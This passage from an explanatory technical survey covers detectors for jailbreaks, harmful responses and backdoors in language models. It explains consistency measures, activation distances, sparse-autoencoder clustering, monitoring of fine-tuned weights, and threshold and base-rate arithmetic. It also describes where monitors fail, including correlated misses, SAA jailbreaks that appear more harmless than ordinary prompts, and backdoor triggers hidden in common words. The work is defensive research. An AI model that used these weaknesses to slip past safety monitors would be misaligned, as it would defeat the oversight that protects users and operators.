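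The results for harmful prompts were much weaker. The better of the two versions missed 16% of the prompts in a collection called AdvBench, 45% in JailbreakBench, 59% in HarmBench and 81% in XSTest. A version of Llama Guard 3 that gives a continuous score missed only 36% in HarmBench.

The most relevant test for chatbot responses used Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a collection of response pairs labeled with the one people preferred. The researchers treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Trust The Typical had an AUROC of about 0.5, and no other method did noticeably better. The researchers explain that even the preferred responses contained a lot of toxic language, and that the two groups had a cosine similarity above 0.95. The labels are also crude, since people may reject a response because it is unhelpful rather than harmful. Even so, good results on toxic comments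 are not evidence that a detector can separate good responses from bad ones on the same topic.

The method is fast enough to use while a chatbot is writing. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for running language models, and set it to check responses about every 20 tokens. Generating responses to 500 prompts took 1.5% longer with the detector, and responses to 5,000 took 6% longer. The chatbot in this test was OPT-125M, a very small model that the researchers chose because it generates text quickly, which makes it harder for the detector to keep up. The test did not measure whether the detector could judge half-finished responses accurately.

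### Disagreement between responses

The third method starts from the idea that jailbreaks often work only some of the time. If a chatbot refuses a request in five responses and complies in five others, the inconsistency suggests that its safety training is close to failing.

Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025), in *NegBLEURT Forest*, measured disagreement by comparing every response to a prompt with all the others. For n responses, the average similarity of response i to the rest is

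(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ S(i, j), summed over every other response j

where S is any measure of similarity between two texts. The researchers took the highest of these averages as the consistency of the whole group, so a low value suggests a jailbreak.

Another measure is semantic entropy. The tester groups responses that have the same meaning and computes −Σ q log q, where q is the share of responses in each group. The value is zero if all the responses have the same meaning and rises as they spread more evenly across groups.

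The table shows both measures applied to ten responses, each either a refusal or a harmful answer. The assumed similarity is 0.9 between two responses of the same kind and 0.2 between a refusal and a harmful answer.

| Harmful responses out of 10 | Highest average similarity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Both measures work well when the chatbot fails half the time, but a jailbreak that always succeeds gets the same scores as one that never does. A single harmful response lowers the highest average similarity only from 0.90 to 0.82, because the nine refusals are still similar to one another. A tester can find the harmful response by looking for the lowest average instead, which is 0.2.

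*Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy* (Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues, 2026) presents SENTRY, an attack detector based on the entropy of a model's outputs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes research projects carried out by AI agents, including an attempt to detect jailbreaks from the semantic entropy of a chatbot's responses. The method did not work well, and the agents turned the project into a study of the cause, which they called the "consistency confound". The last row of the table shows how consistency can mislead this kind of detector.

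Measuring disagreement takes more computation than the other two methods because the chatbot has to answer each prompt several times. With ten responses per prompt, generation takes ten times as much computation, and the detector must compare 45 pairs, so the method suits a search for flaws better than live blocking.

### NegBLEURT Forest

Sleem and colleagues tested which measure of similarity best separates successful jailbreaks from failed ones. They collected 161 harmful prompts, labelled by hand whether each jailbreak had worked, and altered the prompts by inserting, replacing or swapping parts of them. They generated ten responses to each altered prompt. Cosine similarity between embeddings could not separate the two groups. NegBLEURT, a model that compares the meanings of two texts and is sensitive to negation, did better. Its advantage is consistent with the lock-picking example,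 where the two responses differ mainly in whether the chatbot refuses. NegBLEURT still did not separate the groups cleanly, and heavy alterations to the prompts made the separation worse.

NegBLEURT Forest, the researchers' final detector, compares a single response with a reference set of about 50 typical refusals, not with the chatbot's other responses.

The detector reduces the response to one short sentence. A helper model labels each sentence as a refusal, an apology or information, and the detector keeps the clearest refusal or apology, or the first sentence if there is neither. It then embeds this sentence, measures the cosine between the embedding and the centre of the refusals, and computes a NegBLEURT score against each refusal. An Isolation Forest uses all of these numbers to classify the response as an outlier or not.

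An Isolation Forest finds outliers by splitting data at random. It picks one feature, picks a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, and divides the items into those above the value and those below it. It repeats this within each part until every item is alone. An outlier tends to be alone after only a few splits. If nine items have values from 0.80 to 0.90 and a tenth has a value of 0.10, the first split has an 87.5% chance of falling between 0.10 and 0.80 and isolating the tenth item at once. Isolating the other nine takes several more splits.

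One series of splits depends heavily on luck, so the program builds many such "trees" and averages the results. The anomaly score is

score = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the item and c is the number expected for a data set of that size. For 51 items, c is about 7. An item that is alone after two splits on average scores 0.82, and one that needs seven scores 0.5.

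An Isolation Forest splits on features chosen at random, so it can miss an item that is odd in only one feature out of hundreds. NegBLEURT Forest uses an embedding of 768 numbers, about 50 NegBLEURT scores and one cosine. It repeats the scores and the cosine until each group also has 768 numbers, which gives the three groups equal influence.

Sleem and colleagues present their method's lack of a hand-set threshold as an advantage. They set the Isolation Forest to mark exactly one outlier among the refusals and the new response, so the method flags the response only if it stands out more than every refusal. If the response were another refusal of the same kind, this would happen about once in 51 times, a false-positive rate of 2%.

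The actual false-positive rate was much higher. On the unaltered prompts, the detector flagged every successful jailbreak of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with a precision of 82% and 80% respectively. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the other responses from Llama 2 and 17% of those from Gemma. Real refusals evidently vary more than the 50 examples do. Halving the number of examples lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.87 to 0.76 on Llama 2 but made almost no difference on Gemma.

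Using refusals as the reference set limits where the detector can be used. All 161 prompts were harmful, so a refusal was always the right response. With ordinary prompts, a good recipe or correct code would be an outlier among refusals and would probably raise an alarm. The detector also reduces each response to one sentence, so if a chatbot apologises and then gives the harmful instructions anyway, the detector may keep only the apology and miss the instructions.

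A rival method that alters a prompt several times and takes a majority vote on the responses was 99% accurate on Gemma's unaltered prompts, compared with 90% for NegBLEURT Forest. When the researchers swapped parts of the prompts, the rival method's accuracy fell to 60%, while NegBLEURT Forest's was 88%. Sleem and colleagues acknowledge that NegBLEURT Forest is slow and needs testing on more than two models.

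Luo and Gowda tested a simplified version that does compare several responses to the same prompt. It had higher recall than a classifier based on word frequencies, but it raised many false alarms because harmless answers to the same question vary too. The problem was worse for models that rarely produced harmful responses, since almost all the variation came from harmless ones. A tester could reduce these false alarms by labelling each response as a refusal or an answer and measuring disagreement between the labels. This would ignore differences in wording, but it would also give harmful and harmless answers the same label.

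## Scoring responses from the model's internal activations

A detector can also use the activations that a language model computes while it processes a response. LLaMA3-8B, for example, has 32 layers. Each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token and passes these lists to the next layer. Many detectors use only the last token's list, because the model can draw on all the earlier text when it computes it.

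### What access the detector needs

To read activations, a team has to run the model itself. The company that operates a chatbot can do this, and so can anyone who downloads a model with public weights, but a tester who can reach a chatbot only through a website or a paid interface can't. Min, Pham and Sun (2026) state in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* that their detector can't work in such "black-box" settings.

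An outside tester can instead pass the chatbot's responses through a public model and score that model's activations, much as Feng and colleagues did with Gemma 2 9B. But these activations reflect how the public model processes the text, not what the chatbot computed while writing it.

Activations may reveal a request's meaning even when its wording hides it. For example, a harmful request written in cipher looks nothing like the same request in plain English, but if the model can decode the cipher well enough to comply, the meaning must appear somewhere in its activations.

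*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) compared jailbreak prompts with harmless ones in eight open models from the GPT-J, Llama, Mistral and Mamba families. The two groups produced different patterns in the activations, and a classifier trained on labelled jailbreaks could separate them. This shows that the activations contain information that distinguishes jailbreaks, but not that an anomaly detector could find it without labels.

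### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is the distance between a response's activations and the average activations of the reference set. Ordinary distance gives all activations equal weight, although some vary much more than others across harmless responses.

Suppose that a model has only two activations. Both average 0 in the reference set, and they vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is then 2 for the first activation and 0.5 for the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. But the first is only one standard deviation away, which is common, while the second is four away, which is very rare. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation accounts for this:

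distance = √(x₁² / 4 + x₂² / 0.25)

The point (2, 0) now scores √(4 / 4) = 1, and (0, 2) scores √(4 / 0.25) = 4.

Real activations also tend to rise and fall together. Suppose that two activations each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The point (1, 1) follows the usual pattern and (1, −1) breaks it, although both are one standard deviation from the average on each activation. Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account:

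distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the response's list of activations and μ is the average list in the reference set. Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. With this formula, (1, 1) scores 1.03 and (1, −1) scores 4.47.

Feng and colleagues used this distance in the detector that flagged nearly all of their harmless Swahili conversations. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because for 4,096 activations it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If the reference set has fewer examples than there are activations, some directions show no variation and the matrix has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every variance, but this constant can then determine the scores. If the constant is 0.00001, a direction with no variation gets a standard deviation of about 0.003, so a meaningless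 shift of 0.01 counts as more than three standard deviations.

*SCARCE* (2026) measured the Mahalanobis distance of activations from the centre of known failures, rather than from the centre of normal behaviour. The activations came from the guard model Llama Guard and were reduced to 64 dimensions. In 56 of those dimensions, a constant of 0.00001 dominated the variance. The distance was almost useless for detecting jailbreaks, which the paper attributes to amplified noise in those 56 dimensions.

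Min and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about directions with little variation. They report that misbehaviour shows up most clearly there, because harmless prompts hardly move the activations along them. Their detector scores a prompt in three steps, before the model starts to respond.

1. It subtracts each layer's activations from those of the next layer to find how much each activation changed.
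2. It compares each change with the average for 200 harmless examples, divides the difference by the standard deviation, and combines the results into one score per layer. This step ignores correlations, so it needs only thousands of variances instead of millions of covariances.
3. It combines the 28 to 48 layer scores with a full Mahalanobis distance, after adjusting the covariance matrix to make it more stable.

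In tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, the detector flagged 92% to 100% of a well-known group of role-play jailbreaks and 65.5% to 99% of jailbreaks with computer-generated suffixes. The researchers also tested models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger in the prompt. Depending on the model, the false-positive rate in those tests averaged 12% to 16%, which is high for a detector that blocks prompts.

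The two studies used different models and different kinds of activations, so their results don't directly conflict. But a team can't assume that a direction with little variation is informative, and needs some known failures to test whether it is.

### Why distances become unreliable in thousands of dimensions

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, distances behave strangely when there are thousands of activations. Suppose that every activation varies independently with variance σ². The squared difference between two responses then averages 2σ² on each activation, so with d activations the distance between them is about

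√(2σ²d)

*Theory of high-dimensional outliers* (2019) derives the same expression. If each activation follows a bell curve with σ = 1, the average distance between two points is 1.8 in two dimensions and 90.5 in 4,096 dimensions. The standard deviation of these distances only rises from 0.9 to about 1, so it falls from 52% of the average distance to 1.1%. *CFOF* (2019) uses this ratio to measure the problem and notes that a point's nearest and farthest neighbours become harder to tell apart as the number of dimensions grows.

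The large number of activations can hide a failure. If a bad response differs from normal by five standard deviations on a single activation, its typical distance from a harmless response rises only from 90.5 to 90.6. With only two activations, the same shift would be obvious. However, if the response differs by just one standard deviation on all 4,096 activations, the distance rises to 110.9, about 20 standard deviations above the average. *Theory of high-dimensional outliers* similarly concludes that extra dimensions make an outlier easier to separate if it is unusual in a large share of them, and harder if it is unusual in only a few.

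The problem is often less severe in practice. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) points out that many real data sets have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few factors account for most of the variation. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that a noisy data point can still have the correct nearest neighbour even when all the distances are nearly equal in relative terms. So it is reasonable to look for a smaller set of numbers that describes normal responses, or to use only the order of the distances.

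### FREQMASK-KM

Chen and colleagues took the first approach with a detector called FREQMASK-KM. It reads the activations from one middle or later layer at the last token of the model's response.

The detector first passes the activations through a sparse autoencoder. This is a small neural network that turns a list of activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from them. Its training minimises

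‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

where a is the original list, â is the reconstruction and z is the list of features. The first term penalises errors, and the second keeps most of the features at zero. The hope is that each feature stands for a single concept. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each language model on about 206,000 harmless examples. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which roughly 100 were active for a typical example in some of the models.

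The rest of the method has four steps.

1. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the harmless examples into 50 to 200 clusters with similar features. The centre of a cluster is the average of its examples.
2. The detector counts how often each feature is active across all the harmless examples and keeps only the most frequent ones, between 25 and 400 depending on the model. This selection is the "mask".
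3. For a new response, it finds the nearest cluster centre using all the features.
4. It adds up the absolute differences between the response and that centre on the masked features. The sum is the anomaly score.

Suppose there are four features and the mask keeps the first three. A response has the features (3, 0, 5, 1), and two clusters have centres at (2, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 3). The first centre is nearer, at a distance of 4.4 compared with 7.3. The anomaly score is |3 − 2| + |0 − 1| + |5 − 1| = 6.

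Chen and colleagues found that harmful and harmless responses in the same cluster usually activate almost the same features. In the median cluster, the overlap was at least 94% for every model. The harmful responses differed mainly in how strongly those features were active, so keeping the most common features can still help find rare behaviour.

Clustering also reduces the number of dimensions needed to capture most of the variation in the features. For LLaMA3-8B, 72 dimensions accounted for 90% of the variation across all harmless examples. Within a typical cluster, 22 were enough when the researchers kept only the features most often active there.

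The table gives AUROC for FREQMASK-KM, Mahalanobis distance on the original activations, and a supervised probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the same kind of features with examples labeled safe or unsafe. Each figure is an average over three collections, which cover requests for harmful content, toxic language and jailbreaks.

| Model | FREQMASK-KM | Mahalanobis distance | Supervised probe |
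|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.892 | 0.993 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.937 | 0.913 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.843 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.756 | 0.982 |

Averaged over the six models, the new method, FREQMASK-KM, scores 0.881, only slightly better than the 0.870 of the older method, Mahalanobis distance, and it does worse on Gemma. The probe does much better than both, averaging 0.986. Its advantage is larger at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%. On LLaMA3-8B, the probe caught 90.5% of harmful examples at that rate, compared with 45.7% for FREQMASK-KM and 40.9% for Mahalanobis distance.

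Even these results may overstate the anomaly detectors' performance, because the researchers chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires harmful examples. With 100 clusters, increasing the number of features kept by the mask from 25 to 200 raised FREQMASK-KM's AUROC from 0.383 to 0.915 on Qwen3 8B but lowered it from 0.801 to 0.549 on Gemma. A team with no harmful examples would have no sound way to choose between the two masks.

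The detector also reacts strongly to new harmless topics. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the reference set, AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. Correcting the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the new harmless ones, raised AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.986. The correction worked because the harmful examples and the new harmless ones were mostly in different clusters. However, 1% of the harmful examples was about 3,100 items, so the corrected detector needs the kind of labelled data that anomaly detection is supposed to make unnecessary. With roughly ten labelled examples of each kind, AUROC was between 0.730 and 0.892.

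Chen and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how often a detector built from a finite number of harmless examples will disagree with an ideal version. The result helps explain why the method can work with so many features, but it concerns only how well the detector learns what is normal. The researchers say their assumptions about harmless data aren't enough to determine whether harmful responses lie far from normal.

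### Ranking neighbours at each layer

A second approach uses the order of distances but ignores their size. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such detector, MTK. It scores prompts, using the activations at the prompt's last token.

MTK's reference set contains 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones, but no jailbreaks. The researchers call these prompts anchors. At each layer, the detector sorts all 1,600 anchors by their distance from the new prompt, finds the ten nearest harmless anchors and averages their positions in the list.

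A smaller case shows how this works. Suppose that the six nearest anchors are, in order, harmful, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmless and harmless. The three nearest harmless anchors are in positions 3, 5 and 6, so the average is 4.67. In general, the average for the k nearest harmless anchors is

(k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ) / k

where m₁ is the number of harmful anchors ahead of the nearest harmless one, m₂ is the number ahead of the second nearest, and so on. In the example, these numbers are 2, 3 and 3. With k = 10, a prompt whose ten nearest anchors are all harmless gets the lowest possible value, 5.5.

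Each prompt has one value per layer, a sequence Zhang and colleagues call its trajectory. They expected harmless prompts to stay close to harmless anchors in every layer. A jailbreak combines a harmful request with wording meant to make it seem acceptable, so its neighbours may change from layer to layer. In their example, jailbreaks were closer to harmful anchors in the middle layers and moved towards harmless ones in the later layers. An Isolation Forest trained only on harmless trajectories then gives each new trajectory an anomaly score.

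Across ten kinds of jailbreak, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.940 on Llama-2-7B, 0.944 on Llama-3-8B, 0.953 on Mistral-7B and 0.923 on Vicuna-7B. It scored highest of the eight detectors tested in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. However, at a fixed threshold it detects some kinds of jailbreak more reliably than others, which these averages don't show. A threshold set on curated prompts also produces too many false alarms on real traffic.

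Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a shopkeeper's question about common methods of shoplifting. MTK flagged only 2% of them. It probably helped that a quarter of MTK's harmless anchors were similar prompts from the same collection. Adding such prompts to the training data of seven other detectors reduced their false alarms, but usually also reduced the share of jailbreaks they caught.

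MTK's Isolation Forest learns only what harmless trajectories look like, so it can flag a prompt for being unusually close to harmless anchors as well as unusually far from them. MTK therefore doesn't measure how harmful a prompt is, even though it also uses harmful anchors.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found that this happens in practice with SAA jailbreaks, which combine a template with a specially chosen suffix. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, these jailbreaks looked more harmless than ordinary harmless prompts, because fewer harmful anchors ranked closer than their nearest harmless neighbours. Detection AUROC was still between 0.850 and 0.942 because the jailbreaks' trajectories were unusual. On Mistral, the SAA prompts were closer to the harmful anchors, as expected.

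A few bad entries in the reference set can also affect the ranking. Tehabsim and colleagues found three formatting errors among the harmful anchors for Llama-2, and these entries often ranked near SAA prompts. When the researchers drew 50 different reference sets, AUROC for SAA tended to be higher in sets that included more of the errors. Replacing the errors with ordinary harmful prompts lowered AUROC, so part of the detector's measured performance on SAA came from the errors.

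A team could apply the same steps to the last token of a response, with harmless and harmful responses as anchors. The published results are for prompts, so they don't show how well this would work.

### Watching the directions that fine-tuning changed

The detectors above learn which activations are normal and look for departures in any direction. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) instead chooses which directions to watch by examining the model's weights. The method looks for behaviour, such as a backdoor, that someone added during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general "base" model into a particular product.

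The method needs the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned one. For a given weight matrix, let ΔW be the fine-tuned version minus the base version. If a is the list of numbers that enters the matrix, fine-tuning has changed the output by ΔW · a. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits this change into parts:

ΔW · a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

Each u is a direction in which fine-tuning changed the output, and its σ measures how strong the change can be. The researchers keep the 20 strongest directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers.

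While the model runs, the detector computes the cosine between each token's activations and each of these directions. It records the highest and lowest values seen so far in ordinary use. A value outside this range raises an alarm, and the detector then widens the range to include it. A second use of the same trigger may therefore not raise an alarm, so a team that wants to block attacks would have to stop the range from widening.

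The false-positive rate falls as the detector processes more harmless conversations. For a single direction, the newest of n similar conversations has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and a 1/n chance of setting a new low, so with t directions the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this limit is 2.6% after 100,000 conversations and 0.26% after a million. This limit holds only if new conversations resemble the earlier ones.

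Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of trigger and fine-tuning method, using two public collections of chatbot conversations as ordinary traffic. They checked for an alarm after the prompt and after the response. In eight combinations, the detector had flagged 93% to 100% of the conversations with a trigger by the end of the response. In the ninth, it had flagged 27% after the prompt and 67% after the response. The researchers think the rate was lower because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic. The detector did much better with different trigger words.

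The false-positive rate was between 0.20% and 0.70% on the ordinary conversations and between 0.07% and 0.39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. These rates are much lower than the 12% to 16% that Min and colleagues reported for backdoored models, but Min and colleagues' method needs only 200 harmless examples and no base model. Zhong and Raghunathan also measured their rates largely on the same kind of traffic they used to set the ranges, so users with different habits would probably cause more false alarms.

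The choice of directions seems to matter. On five backdoored models, Zhong and Raghunathan compared their weight-based detector with one that measures only the overall size of the difference between the two models' activations. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the simpler detector caught more than 96% of triggered prompts on two of the models but only 12%, 20% and 52% on the others. The weight-based detector caught at least 98.7% on all five, with a false-positive rate below 2%.

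A further test used three models trained to "forget" certain topics, such as Harry Potter or dangerous biology. The detector flagged 91% of conversations about those topics for one model, 95% for another and only 36% for the third. It wrongly flagged 0.7% to 1.8% of ordinary conversations. Results for a specific trigger phrase therefore don't carry over reliably to broader changes in behaviour.

The same directions can help a team search for unexpected behaviour without setting a threshold. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines and had a language model describe what these had in common. For Qwen, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for each other model. They then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate.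 Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

A search like this can reveal a backdoor only if the trigger appears somewhere in the conversations. It is also poorly suited to finding flaws that the base model already had, because it monitors only what fine-tuning changed.

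## Setting the threshold and counting false alarms

A team using an anomaly detector must choose the score above which a response raises an alarm. The usual method needs no harmful examples. The team picks the false-positive rate it will accept, α, and scores a calibration set of harmless responses. It then sets the threshold at the score that only a share α of them exceed. With 1,000 calibration responses and an α of 1%, the threshold is the eleventh-highest score, which leaves ten responses above it.

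If 10 of 1,000 calibration responses exceed the threshold, the false-positive rate on new responses can differ from 1% by chance, because ten is a small number. When k of n calibration responses exceed the threshold, the rate on new responses of the same kind averages (k + 1)/(n + 1), with a standard deviation of roughly √(k + 1)/(n + 1). For a threshold set at 1%, the actual rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.8% with 1,000 calibration responses, and between 0.8% and 1.2% with 10,000.

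Feng and colleagues used 2,160 harmless conversations, so about 22 of them determined the 1% threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used 10,000 harmless prompts to set thresholds for seven monitors. Four are safety classifiers that read the prompt's text, and three read the activations the prompt causes in Gemma-4-31B-IT. None of the seven is an anomaly detector, but the threshold rule works the same way for any program that produces a score.

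### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot gives a million responses a day, 100 of them bad, and the detector has a recall of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The number of bad responses is invented. The recall is roughly the average that Feng and colleagues' combination of a safety classifier and Mahalanobis distance achieved at that false-positive rate across seven kinds of failure missing from its training data. Their monitor scored whole conversations.

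The detector catches 45 of the 100 bad responses. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is therefore 45 out of 10,044, or about 0.45%, and a reviewer has to check 223 alarms on average to find one bad response. In general, if π is the share of responses that are bad, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

An alarm is still informative, since it raises the chance that a response is bad from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 223. The absence of an alarm is much less informative. The detector missed 55 bad responses among the 989,956 it didn't flag, so the chance that an unflagged response is bad falls only to about 1 in 18,000.

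The table shows how precision depends on the false-positive rate when 100 of a million responses are bad.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision with 45% recall | Precision with 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.45% | 0.99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 31% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 82% | 91% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, even a detector that missed nothing would have a precision below 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate by a factor of ten raises precision far more than perfecting recall does. But raising the threshold to reduce false positives also lowers recall.

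Precision figures from published tests depend just as heavily on the share of bad items in the test. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, reports precision as if 8% of queries were malicious. It counts a monitor as informative if at least 70% of its alarms are correct and it misses at most 25% of malicious queries. None of the models met both conditions. For most chatbots, 8% is a high assumption. The detector in the example above would have a precision of 80% if 8% of responses were bad.

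### The same problem in network security

People tend to ignore how rare an event is when they judge what a positive test means. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson applied it to programs that look for intruders in computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

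Axelsson then imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall and the same false-positive rate, 58% would be real. If the office accepted 100 false alarms a day, at most 2 alarms in 102 would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would stop caring about them. He found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations and factories suggested that most would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false.

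He also compared this requirement with published tests. All the anomaly detection results he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, although he found only one suitable report on the method. Some detectors that looked for known signs of particular attacks came close to meeting the requirement.

Ten years later, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intruders despite much research on it. Part of their answer was that errors do more harm in this field. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, but each false alarm about an intruder takes up an analyst's time. The analyst also learns only that some activity is unusual, not what it means. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow, which is hard to do when the purpose is to find chatbot failures that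 nobody has thought of.

### Adding a second check

One remedy is to check every alarm a second time, with a slower and more accurate program, before a person sees it. Suppose the second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 40 of the 45 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.45% to 29%, and the team has about 140 alarms to check each day instead of 10,044.

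Before any check, the odds that a response is bad are 100 to 999,900. An alarm from the first check multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false-positive rate, 45% / 1% = 45. If the second check also flags the response, the odds are multiplied by a further 90% / 1% = 90.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop its chatbot from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A simple classifier reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during every exchange. If its score is high enough, a second classifier that uses more compute reads the text, and the system combines both scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the first stage sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 500 in a million. So about 0.9% of the exchanges that reached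 the second stage were flagged. The 0.05% includes any real attacks the system flagged, so it isn't a false-positive rate, but the false-positive rate can hardly be higher.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because it only sends flagged exchanges to the second stage and doesn't refuse any itself. It must miss few attacks, though, because the second stage checks only what the first one flags. For an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their known attacks, and about 10% of the traffic went on to the second stage.

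Both their classifiers learned from labelled examples of a specific harm. A second check for an anomaly detector is harder to build because it must recognise harms that nobody has specified in advance.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a system with two thresholds. To save computation, a lightweight classifier decides the cases where its score is clearly low or clearly high, and a language model judges only those in between. When bad responses are very rare, the upper threshold has to be extremely strict, because anything above it raises an alarm without being checked by the language model.

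### When both checks make the same mistakes

The figure of 100 remaining false alarms is right only if the second check dismisses the first check's false alarms as reliably as it dismisses other harmless responses. This is doubtful, because both checks may flag a harmless answer that is in a rare language or about a sensitive subject.

In Karne's results, the best pair of monitors together flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts when each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1%. Adding the two rates gives 2%, so both monitors must have flagged about 0.2% of the prompts. If their errors had been independent, both would have flagged only 0.01%. When one monitor flagged a harmless prompt, the other had roughly a 20% chance of flagging it too, instead of 1%. Some of the shared alarms may have been correct, because the prompts came from real users and automatic filtering may have left a few harmful ones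 among them.

If the second check in the example also kept 20% of the first one's false alarms, about 2,000 would remain each day instead of 100, and precision would fall from 29% to 2%.

Two monitors can also miss the same harmful prompts. In Karne's study, 15 of the 21 possible pairs did so more often than they would have if their errors were independent. This matters for teams that raise an alarm when either of two monitors flags a prompt, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. When Karne adjusted the thresholds so that each pair flagged only 1% of harmless prompts in total, no pair combined this way beat the best single monitor.

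*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on language models that search for security holes, warns that two checks built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different instructions. A second check adds nothing if it always gives the same result as the first. For the second check, the paper recommends a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the first model can't fake. Kaynar and colleagues used a fixed rule of this kind when they compared an agent's final figures with its tools' output.

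Cunningham and colleagues found some support for combining checks that use different evidence. On attempted jailbreaks, their activation-based classifier's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing an activation-based classifier with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers. But using different evidence doesn't guarantee independent errors. Karne's monitors included both kinds and still missed many of the same prompts, mainly harmful requests in mild language. A team should therefore run both checks on the same harmless responses and count how many trigger both, rather than multiply the two published false alarm rates.

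### More chances to raise an alarm

Testers usually collect several responses to each prompt, because one response can easily miss a failure. If they flag the prompt when any of five responses raises an alarm, a false-positive rate of 1% per response can become

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

per prompt. Out of 10,000 harmless prompts, about 490 would then need checking instead of 100. This is the rate for independent errors. Responses to the same prompt often resemble one another, so the real rate will usually lie somewhere between 1% and 4.9%.

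The chance of a false alarm also grows whenever a detector scores something in parts. A conversation with ten responses has up to a 9.6% chance of at least one false alarm. A detector that checks a response every 20 tokens makes 20 checks on a 400-token response. If each check had an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the response would have an 18% chance of raising a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues' first classifier scores every token, so they average its output over neighbouring tokens to keep one odd token from causing an alarm.

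A team that flags prompts can avoid the problem by calibrating the threshold on prompts instead of individual responses. It collects five responses to each harmless calibration prompt, keeps the highest of the five scores, and chooses the threshold that 1% of these highest scores exceed. If errors are independent, this is equivalent to a false-positive rate of about 0.2% for each response. The stricter threshold loses some of the recall that the extra responses were meant to add.

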